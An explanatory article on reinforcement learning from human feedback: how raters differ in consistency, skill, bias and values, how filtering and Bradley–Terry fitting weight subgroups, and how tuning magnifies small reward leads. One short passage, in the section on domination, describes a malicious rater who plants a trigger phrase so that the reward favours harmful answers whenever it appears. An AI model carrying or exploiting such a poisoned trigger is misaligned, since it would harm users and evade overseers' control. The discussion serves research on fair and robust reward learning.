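# Differences between human raters in AI training, and whether proportional representation keeps any group from dominating the learned reward

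## What is a learned reward, and in what ways do raters differ?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of its output. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The people who make these comparisons are called raters (also annotators, labellers, evaluators or teachers in research papers), and they are often contractors. The developer uses their choices to fit a function that scores any answer, called the learned reward or reward model, and then tunes the chatbot to score highly on it.

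The standard method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of such comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with a team of 40 contractors. Raters preferred the answers of the tuned model, InstructGPT, to those of an untuned model more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was tuned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers.

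### From comparisons to a tuned model

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break RLHF into three steps. (Ouyang and colleagues number them differently, because they first had contractors write model answers for GPT-3 to imitate.)

The first step is to collect comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the best one or ranks them all. The dataset includes the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the rater's reasons.

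The second step is to fit the reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

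The formula can also be used to estimate the gap from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap is about 1. The result is the same whether all 100 lean towards A but sometimes choose B by mistake, or 73 strongly prefer A and 27 strongly prefer B.

In the third step the developer tunes the policy, which is the chatbot's probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers with a high reward, while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Liu and colleagues write the penalty's strength as τ. In the ideal result they give, each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. A weak penalty (small τ) therefore turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. Some developers skip the separate reward model and tune the policy directly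 on the comparisons, but the most common such method, direct preference optimization, relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Raters who are more or less consistent

The formula above treats all raters as interchangeable. A common repair is to give each rater a consistency parameter, β, which multiplies the reward gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

With the same gap of 1, a rater with β = 3 chooses the better answer 95% of the time and a rater with β = 0.5 only 62% of the time, though both value the two answers identically. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, so the votes carry no information about the reward. However, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) shows that a rater with a lower β can sometimes teach more, because the frequency of the mistakes reveals how large the gap is, while a rater who never errs reveals only which answer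 is better.

Fitting a single formula to raters with different β distorts the learned reward, even when the raters share the same values. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) cites a proof that no single Bradley–Terry model can represent such a mixture. For example, an equal mix of the two raters above chooses the better answer 79% of the time when the gap is 1 and 86% of the time when it is 2. A single Bradley–Terry rater who matched the 79% figure would choose correctly 93% of the time at a gap of 2.

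### Four reasons for one dissenting vote

β covers only part of how raters differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted real disagreements between raters by cause, and one of their examples will do for all the kinds that matter here. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer spends 356 words on a numbered list of factors to consider. The other takes 53 words to reply that it comes down to personal preference. Suppose (the votes are invented) that four raters see the pair, three choose the short answer and the fourth chooses the long one.

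The fourth rater may lack skill. Perhaps the long answer contains a false claim about which metal tarnishes, and she knows nothing about jewellery. She wants accurate answers as much as the others do but cannot recognise one on this subject. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) defines expertise as the ability to judge reliably by one's own underlying preferences. It lets β vary with the question as well as with the rater, since someone who judges recipes almost perfectly might be useless at judging claims about metals.

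A rater's vote may be noise. She may have clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention, and would choose the other answer if she saw the same pair tomorrow. Noise of this sort averages out over many votes. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work push the labels systematically in one direction, in which case averaging would not remove the error.

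A rater may instead have a bias. Asked to pick the more helpful answer, she may take length as a sign of helpfulness, and she would make the same choice each time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this verbosity bias among the common sources of error in preference data, along with a tendency to favor wrong answers that read fluently. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found similar biases in reward models and AI judges, with a 60.1% preference for verbose answers and an 89.5% preference for structured ones, although these figures do not show how far human raters share those biases.

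Finally, she may have different values. In that case her rating isn't a mistake, because she has understood the instructions and noticed everything the others noticed. She likes to have the considerations set out so that she can decide for herself.

In all four cases the dataset records the same thing, one vote for the long answer over the short one. More information would help distinguish some of these cases. Asking her again exposes noise, and telling her about the tarnish exposes a lack of skill. Separating a bias from a value difference is harder, because it depends on what she was supposed to be judging, and the instructions often leave that open. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each would easily pass a consistency test,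 and their disagreement would look like a clash of values even though they are answering different questions. The paper also warns that some raters have no preference on a given pair and answer only because the task requires it.

Bias is also hard to tell apart from a difference in values mathematically. In a simulation for *ABC-Align* (2026), noise is a random number added to the difference between two true rewards, while a biased teacher judges by a different reward, the true one tilted in some other direction. The equation for the biased teacher would be the same if the teacher were described as holding other values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They imagine an observer who knows a person's behaviour perfectly and wants to split it into what the person values and how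 well they pursue it. The split is never unique. In the formula above, a rater with reward r and consistency β behaves exactly like one with reward −r and consistency −β, who reliably picks what they like less. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, since the reversed one is about as simple. More votes from the same people will not solve it either, so somebody has to make an assumption about what counts as an error.

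### Error to correct, or claim to represent?

That assumption depends on what the raters are there for. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the "true label", and reserves "signal" for disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. But the dispute is over whether a true label exists and who sets it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles that a developer may give raters, usually without saying which.

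In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, raters judge cases that the designers have no time for. A vote is right if the designers would have cast it. The designers can overrule the fourth rater on the necklace when they disagree with her, and drop her if she diverges too often. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI selected its raters partly by their agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%.

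Raters in the second role supply evidence, sometimes about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. More skilled raters' votes should then count for more, and a majority of competent raters is more likely to be right than any one of them. At other times the evidence is about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. If a quarter of the community dissents, their dissent is part of the finding, and Coyne argues that the developer should keep the percentage instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

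In the third role, authority, raters act as a kind of miniature legislature. Their votes bind the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not the developer finds them persuasive. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative selection of raters and a developer who has agreed to be bound. Checking these raters against the designers' own answers, or against one another, would defeat the purpose. The developer must therefore count the fourth rater's vote rather than delete it as a mistake, though she may still lose, since majority rule is one legitimate way to settle a disagreement.

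Coyne thinks raters' role should depend on the question. He sides with the designers on matters of style, so he would probably let them overrule the fourth rater about the necklace. He favours authority when the question is whether a chatbot should take a position in a political controversy. This seems sensible, but someone must first decide which questions are matters of style, and at present the developer does. His sharpest criticism is of training pipelines that mix roles. A company that recruits raters to represent the public and then removes the outliers has gone back to extension, and minority preferences are the most likely to be lost.

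### What domination would mean

Casper and colleagues warn that current techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority wins when preferences differ. A subgroup (any set of raters, whether or not they share a demographic trait) dominates when its control over the reward or the policy goes well beyond its share of the population. "Control" can mean at least four things, and each must be measured differently.

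To measure a subgroup's share of influence on the reward, researchers can give its votes slightly more weight, or remove them, then refit the reward and see how far the scores move. They can then compare that movement with what the other subgroups' votes produce.

One measure of a subgroup's power is how often it could reverse which answer scores higher by changing its own votes. The subgroup's size is a poor guide to this. If three blocs hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes and the majority decides, any two can win together, so the smallest bloc has as much power as the others.

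A subgroup's share of the final answers is how often the tuned policy gives the answer that subgroup prefers, on prompts where subgroups want different things.

One can test for gain from misreporting by having a subgroup's members vote strategically and checking whether the tuned policy then serves their real preferences better. Suppose a developer averages scores from 1 to 5. One rater honestly gives the long answer 4 and the short one 3, and another gives them 2 and 4, so the short answer wins. If the first rater exaggerates to 5 and 1, the long answer wins.

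A subgroup can pass one of these tests and fail another. Casper and colleagues describe a malicious rater who prefers harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appears in the conversation. They say it is unclear whether such attacks are feasible. If one worked, the rater would have almost no influence on the reward overall but nearly complete control over it on prompts that contain the phrase.

### Proportional panels and proportional answers

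"Proportional representation" can describe either the raters or the finished model. Panel proportionality means that each group's share of the raters equals its share of the population. This differs from diversity, because a diverse panel may include every relevant group without matching their population shares. Coyne argues that diversity is the better aim when raters are there to spot harms that others would miss. Output proportionality means that the finished model gives each group's preferred answer with a probability close to that group's share of the population.

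A proportional panel does not by itself produce proportional outputs. Suppose that 60% of a population wants short answers and 40% wants long ones, and that a developer recruits a proportional panel whose members all vote reliably. The fitted reward gap is about 0.41 in favour of the short answer. If the untuned model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model gives short answers 60% of the time with a penalty of τ = 1, which is proportional, but 98% of the time with τ = 0.1. The panel and the reward are the same in both cases, and only the penalty in the third step of training differs.

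Output proportionality is also not always desirable. Casper and colleagues note that if an assistant is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes, it is better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. If a minority of raters is wrong about a fact, a model with proportional outputs would repeat their error in proportion to their share of the raters. The case for output proportionality is strongest where raters report a community's divided tastes or have authority of their own, though even there majority rule is an alternative.

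## How much of the disagreement between raters is noise?

If the fourth rater's vote for the long necklace answer was noise, it may well change when the developer asks her again, whereas a vote that came from a lack of skill, a bias or a difference in values should stay the same. The developer can repeat questions to many raters and compare how often they change their own answers with how often they disagree with one another.

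### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a rater picks the short answer with probability p each time she sees the pair, and each choice is independent of the last. She answers the same way twice if she picks the short answer both times or the long answer both times:

chance of agreeing with herself = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a rater compares the same two answers twice, each time independently choosing the shorter one with probability p. She agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% if she flips a coin and 100% if she always makes the same choice. If she leans towards the short answer and agrees with herself 80% of the time, p is about 0.89. Two raters who both have p = 0.89 also agree with each other 80% of the time, because the same formula applies. Four such raters would split three to one in favour of the short answer 31% of the time, so a lone dissenter is weak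 evidence of a minority view.

If raters agree with each other less than they agree with themselves, their probabilities must differ. For two raters with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the relationship is exact:

disagreement with each other = average disagreement with themselves + (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term on the right is noise and the second is stable difference. If two raters each agree with themselves 80% of the time, and want the same answer on three-quarters of questions and opposite answers on the rest, they agree with each other 65% of the time. Noise accounts for 20 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, slightly more than half, and stable difference accounts for the other 15.

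However, a stable difference between raters may not be a difference in values. Suppose two raters both prefer the short answer, but one chooses it with probability p = 0.95 and the other with p = 0.6. They agree with themselves 71% of the time on average but with each other only 59% of the time, because one is more reliable. Differences in skill or bias would also make raters agree with each other less than with themselves. Reliability can also vary between questions. An average self-agreement of 80% could come from a rater with p = 0.89 on every question, or from one who is certain about 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%.

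The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first answer and that p stays constant. If a rater remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will look more consistent than she is, and the calculation will count some noise as a value difference. She will look noisier than she is if her views or standards change between the two askings. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that the extra work of repeated questions can also make raters careless or lax. Practice may change raters too, and *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a way to check for this by having them label the same texts before and after a long labelling job.

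### What repeated questions have found

Researchers rarely report how consistently raters judge the same item when they see it again, according to a systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023). When researchers do report this, the task is often something other than choosing between chatbot answers.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. Different raters agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This looks like a stable difference between people, though the two results use different measures and a one-point change on a five-point scale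 is not trivial.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Raters could give an item more than one label if they were unsure, but in 83% of responses they gave only one, so much of the variation came from people with different definite views. However, a person's definite view can still change from one month to the next.

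The *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found the reverse pattern. Two raters rescored the subjectivity of 250 texts. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Except by chance, that cannot happen if each rater's tendencies stay constant. Perhaps the raters' standards converged between the two rounds. The choice of texts might also explain the result, because the rescored set included texts whose original scores were more than 50 points apart, and those scores may have been unusually noisy.

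Even a person's disagreement with herself is not always random. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's causal function, then do it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The labels followed much the same sequence both times, but started one step apart. The study had only one reader, but estimating noise from her repeated ratings would have counted this whole shift as noise.

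None of these studies measures both rates on choices between chatbot answers, so the share of noise in RLHF data remains unknown.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyse two datasets that are closer to RLHF, in which people scored AI-related text. In PRISM, a varied group of people talked with several language models and scored their answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 US raters scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

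Li and colleagues treat the disagreement in their data as mostly meaningful. They gave a language model 100 of a rater's scores and had it predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the average scores of all raters instead. A rater's own scores would not improve the predictions if the differences between raters were pure noise. But part of the gain may come from raters' scoring habits, such as using the top of the scale more often.

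Ghafouri and colleagues looked instead for raters who contradicted themselves. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 PRISM pairs and 36% of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

Both figures probably overstate the noise. In at least 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two answers were not identical, so one may have been better. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and by the paper's own analysis four of those pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the score. In a stricter count, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points on the three pairs that make the same request in different words. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. On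 the other four pairs, 8% of scores put the two prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so these percentages depend on that person's judgement.

PRISM also contains some exact repeats, where the same person scored the same answer from the same model on different occasions. In 44 cases the scores differed by 15 points or more, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four types.

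| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever seems salient | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better; interpret with caution |
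| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection can't be good scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on some issues people's survey answers at different times were barely correlated. The idea of a constructed preference comes from research on decision-making, which found, for example, that people react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. A constructed preference still carries some information about which considerations the rater tends to weigh.

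The table does not show how common each type is among raters in general. It leaves out every repeat where the scores were close, and the sorting relied heavily on the content. The researchers classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about them. That is plausible, but it is an inference about what the raters were thinking.

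Consistency checks cannot catch the raters described earlier who each read "helpful" in their own way, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. In the calculation above, such raters would have high agreement with themselves and low agreement with each other, just as if their values differed. A clearer question can fix a misreading, but a real clash of values requires deciding whose view should count. To tell the two apart, a developer can interview raters about how they understood the criteria, or test statistically whether a question works differently for different groups.

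### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average scores by 13.2 points. No PluriHarms rater scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency indirectly. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation among the same number of scores drawn at random from that rater. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores drawn at random.

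The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Raters who appear inconsistent on this measure were therefore more permissive. If they really are inconsistent, their errors lower harm scores on average, and collecting more votes will not remove that bias.

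The headline numbers overstate the effect of dropping the less consistent half of the raters, though. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline 18.7% seems to come from adding these together, which gives 28 of 150 prompts. Dropping the less consistent half flipped only 17, or 11%. Some of those would have flipped with any random half of the raters, because many PluriHarms prompts are borderline by design.

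A bigger problem is that the ratio may not measure inconsistency at all. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts of varying severity. If five prompts about self-harm range from mild to extreme, a strict rater might score all five 90, while a more permissive rater might score them 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90. The permissive rater's scores vary far more within the theme, yet each rater might give exactly the same scores again tomorrow. Dividing by a rater's overall variation corrects for raters who spread their scores widely everywhere, but not for those who draw finer distinctions within a harmful theme. So the link between inconsistency and permissiveness could partly be an artifact of the measure.

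### Would filtering remove some groups more than others?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 PluriHarms raters. This is some evidence that the filter would not single out a demographic group.

This evidence is weak, however, because even a small difference between groups could matter when a filter removes half the raters. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's on average, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But individual raters' ratios also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if the estimate is right, the filter would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The estimates for Black and LGBTQ raters are also too imprecise to rule out an imbalance of that size.

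Given the correlation of −0.65, the half of raters that the filter discards consists disproportionately of people who see less harm. They are a subgroup too, and removing them gives stricter raters more influence. Little is lost if the permissive raters are answering at random, but if they are drawing finer distinctions, the filter removes a minority view by treating it as poor-quality data.

This bears on the paper's main claim, that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The logic is sound as far as it goes, since nobody can represent a preference that doesn't exist, and a method that treats every inconsistency as a value difference will end up tailoring a chatbot to people's guesses.

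One objection is that ordinary noise models already handle non-attitudes. Suppose 30% of the votes on a pair of answers are coin flips and the other 70% favour the shorter answer four to one. The shorter answer still wins, with 71% of the vote instead of 80%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no single noise model suits every type of non-attitude they identify, since some answers carry no information and others shift systematically with the wording. That reply works for the wording effects, but pure coin flips only shrink the gap, and a developer could do more harm by excluding the wrong raters.

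Another objection is that checking validity is itself part of aggregation, because a rule that excludes a rater gives that rater a weight of zero. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting by these measures produces a better reward model.

Its practical advice is more modest and easier to accept. It recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In its example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget. That is enough to estimate a dataset's average noise to within a few percentage points, but not to judge individual raters, since a rater's self-agreement on 20 repeated choices has a margin of error of almost 20 points either way.

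### Tired or distressed raters

The repeat calculation assumes that noise is independent from one vote to the next. The shifts in rater state that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers would break this assumption. Raters who work long shifts or read disturbing material may change what they reward, and colleagues under the same conditions may change in the same direction. The paper predicts that strained raters will favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation.

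Suppose, using the paper's illustrative numbers, that raters cast 20% of their votes while strained, and that strain raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall vote for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, however many votes the developer collects, and the fitted reward gap goes from 0 to 0.12. With the weak penalty from the earlier example (τ = 0.1), the tuned model would then give the validating answer 77% of the time instead of 50%. If strain also makes colleagues' votes move together, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

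The paper lists signs of such a shift in real data. Raters' choices would drift during a session, and more so after a run of distressing prompts. Raters at the same contractor would shift together when their conditions changed, such as when the volume of sensitive material jumped. The hypothesis loses support if choices stay stable after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

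Nobody appears to have tested this on RLHF votes. The paper contains no data from preference raters, and its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Its planned pilot would look for the predicted style in the answers of three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. But OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings used to train that model, so the pilot can test the measuring instrument but not the effect of human fatigue.

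The closest evidence comes from other labelling tasks. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, note that hate-speech labels depend on emotional and moral reactions, and that human judgements are rarely consistent over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), raters labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.98 when they labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, and about 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. How fast they worked made no difference. Changes in mood or fatigue, which the study did not measure, could produce this pattern, but so could raters conferring, or harder tweets in the later batches, where the gaps were longest.

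A developer could test directly whether tired raters' inconsistency is random noise by repeating questions early and late in a shift. If a rater's probability p of choosing the long answer stays constant, the rater is equally likely to switch from long to short as from short to long, each with probability p(1 − p). If tired raters switch mostly in one direction, and rested raters who see the same pairs again do not, the cause is not random noise.

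## How does pooling ratings give some raters more influence than others?

When ratings are pooled, a group whose members make more random mistakes loses influence, even though random noise averages out over many votes. The group's mistaken votes cancel some of its intended ones, so the pooled result moves towards groups that make fewer mistakes.

### A consistent minority can outvote a majority

Suppose two groups of raters want opposite answers to a prompt and care equally about getting them. Raters in the first group value answer A at 1 more than answer B, and raters in the second value B at 1 more than A. The first group has β = 3. The second has β = 0.5, perhaps because its members are reading in a second language or have less time for each question. Raters in the first group then choose A with probability 0.953, and raters in the second choose it with probability 0.378. If the first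 group makes up a share s of all raters:

pooled preference for A = 0.953 × s + 0.378 × (1 − s)

A's share of the votes passes 50% when s reaches 21.3%. At s = 30%, A wins 55% of the votes although 70% of the raters want B, and the fitted reward is 0.20 higher for A than for B. This is entirely because the groups differ in consistency; if both had β = 3, A would win 32% of the votes.

Raters who choose more consistently therefore have more influence on the pooled result. A rater in the first group chooses A 45 percentage points more often than chance, while a rater in the second group chooses it only 12 points less often, so one consistent rater counts for as much as 3.7 inconsistent ones. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the pooled preference only settles more firmly on 55%. This happens even if every rater answers honestly, and a developer who looks only at the pooled votes sees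 an ordinary 55–45 split.

### Tuning magnifies small leads

Tuning can turn a lead of 0.20 in reward into a strong preference for A. In the ideal result given earlier, tuning divides the reward gap by the penalty τ, so with τ = 0.05 the gap grows from 0.20 to 4.0. If the untuned model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model gives A 98% of the time. The table shows how sharply this percentage depends on the make-up of the raters.

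| Share of consistent raters | Votes for A | Reward gap in favour of A | Tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | −0.26 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 49% | −0.03 | 36% |
| 25% | 52% | 0.09 | 85% |
| 30% | 55% | 0.20 | 98% |

The starting model also matters, but less than one might expect. If 30% of raters were consistent and the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, the tuned model would still give A 86% of the time.

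Tuning magnifies the lead of whichever group is ahead. If the two groups were equally consistent, the 70% majority would get its answer almost every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute part of the problem to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and call the extreme case preference collapse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this collapse as probability concentrating on a few high-reward answers, even where the reward would support a wider range.

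### Consistency or strength of feeling?

The conclusion that the 30% minority dominates in this example depends on the assumption that both groups care equally. Suppose instead that all the raters have β = 3, and that the second group values B only 1/6 higher than A. β times the gap is still 0.5, so these raters still choose A with probability 0.378, and every vote has the same probability as before.

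Economists use the word utility for how much a person values something, and a utilitarian picks the option with the highest average utility. In the second version, choosing A over B raises average utility by 0.30 through the first group's gains and lowers it by only 0.12 through the second group's losses. A utilitarian would therefore choose A, so pooling the votes gave the right result by that standard. In the original version, a utilitarian would choose B. A developer can't determine from the pooled votes which version is true. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can vote identically but have different average utilities, unless the chance of choosing an answer is a linear function of the utility gap.

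Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make a seemingly opposite complaint, that RLHF gives the most confident people too little influence. In their example, 70% of users prefer one answer by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by some larger amount. If that amount is 10, the minority's answer has the higher average utility, by 2.3, but the majority's answer gets 51% of the votes and the higher reward. Even if the minority's preference were a hundred times stronger, the vote shares would barely change.

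Both complaints come from the shape of the logistic curve. How far a rater's votes lean from an even split depends on β multiplied by the utility gap. The lean is 12 percentage points when this product is 0.5, 23 points when it is 1, and 45 points when it is 3, and it never exceeds 50. In the running example, the first group's product is six times the second's, but its voting weight is only 3.7 times as great. That is too much weight if the first group's raters are merely more careful, and too little if they care six times as much.

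Aouad and colleagues prove a version of this for many answers at once. When the differences between the compared answers follow a bell curve, RLHF learns a weighted average of people's utilities, and people whose choices are more predictable get less weight per unit of utility. In their formula, this weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preference, so the person's total influence levels off as the preference gets stronger. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that the most confident people lose all influence in the limit.

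A developer who knew everyone's utilities could improve on RLHF by reweighting the sources of training data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers how giving one source slightly more weight affects average utility. At the RLHF solution, these effects cancel out across sources, but the weights are optimal only if each effect is zero. Otherwise, the developer could raise average utility by shifting weight from one source to another, for instance from the consistent raters to the inconsistent ones in the original version of the example.

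### With three or more answers, the fit follows the Borda rule

If raters compare only two answers, the one that gets more than half the votes ends up with the higher reward. When there are three or more, fitting the reward model turns a table of pairwise results into one score per answer. It does this by the Borda count, a voting rule more than two centuries old, though nobody chose that rule for this purpose.

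To derive it, assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer to a prompt its own score. Write P(y over z) for the share of votes that y gets against z, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The developer draws pairs of answers at random, and the Bradley–Terry fit looks for the rewards that minimise this loss:

loss = −average over pairs of [P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

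Now raise the reward of a single answer y by a tiny amount. Differentiating shows that the loss changes in proportion to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

At the best fit no small change can reduce the loss, so this must be zero for every answer. Rearranging gives

average over z of P(y over z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. The right side depends on y only through its reward and increases with that reward. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, so the fit ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does.

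According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the last equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later applied the result to RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also raises the probability of answers in order of their Borda scores.

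The fit matches each answer's average result, but it can get individual pairs wrong. Suppose the question about gold and silver necklaces also has a medium-length answer. Of 100 raters, 51 rank the answers short, medium, long, the other 49 rank them medium, long, short, and nobody makes mistakes. The short answer beats each of the others with 51% of the vote, so its Borda score is 51% and it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each alternative. The medium answer loses to the short one but beats the long one unanimously, so its Borda score is 74.5%. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.71 for medium, 0 for short and −0.80 for long. These rewards predict that 67% of raters prefer the medium answer to the short one, but only 49% do.

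The Borda rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. This gives a minority some protection, since a bloc with 51% of the raters doesn't automatically get its favourite answer. The protection works only if the model has produced a compromise answer for raters to vote on.

The standard objection is that the Borda rule also favors bland responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have only 1, yet medium summaries get the highest Borda score. Their lead is small, with a fitted gap of about 0.013. Even with a penalty of τ = 0.05, a model that initially wrote each length equally often would write medium summaries 39% of the time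 after tuning. A model tuned on the true averages with the same penalty would write them less than 0.1% of the time. Most of the harm in this example comes from shrinking a real difference in utility, and little comes from reversing the ranking.

A real reward model uses a single neural network to score every answer to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the fit can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. This happens when the features that separate the two answers matter little for most of the other comparisons. The Borda result therefore describes the ranking that the training objective pushes toward, and a real reward model may depart from it.

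### Taking majority votes first

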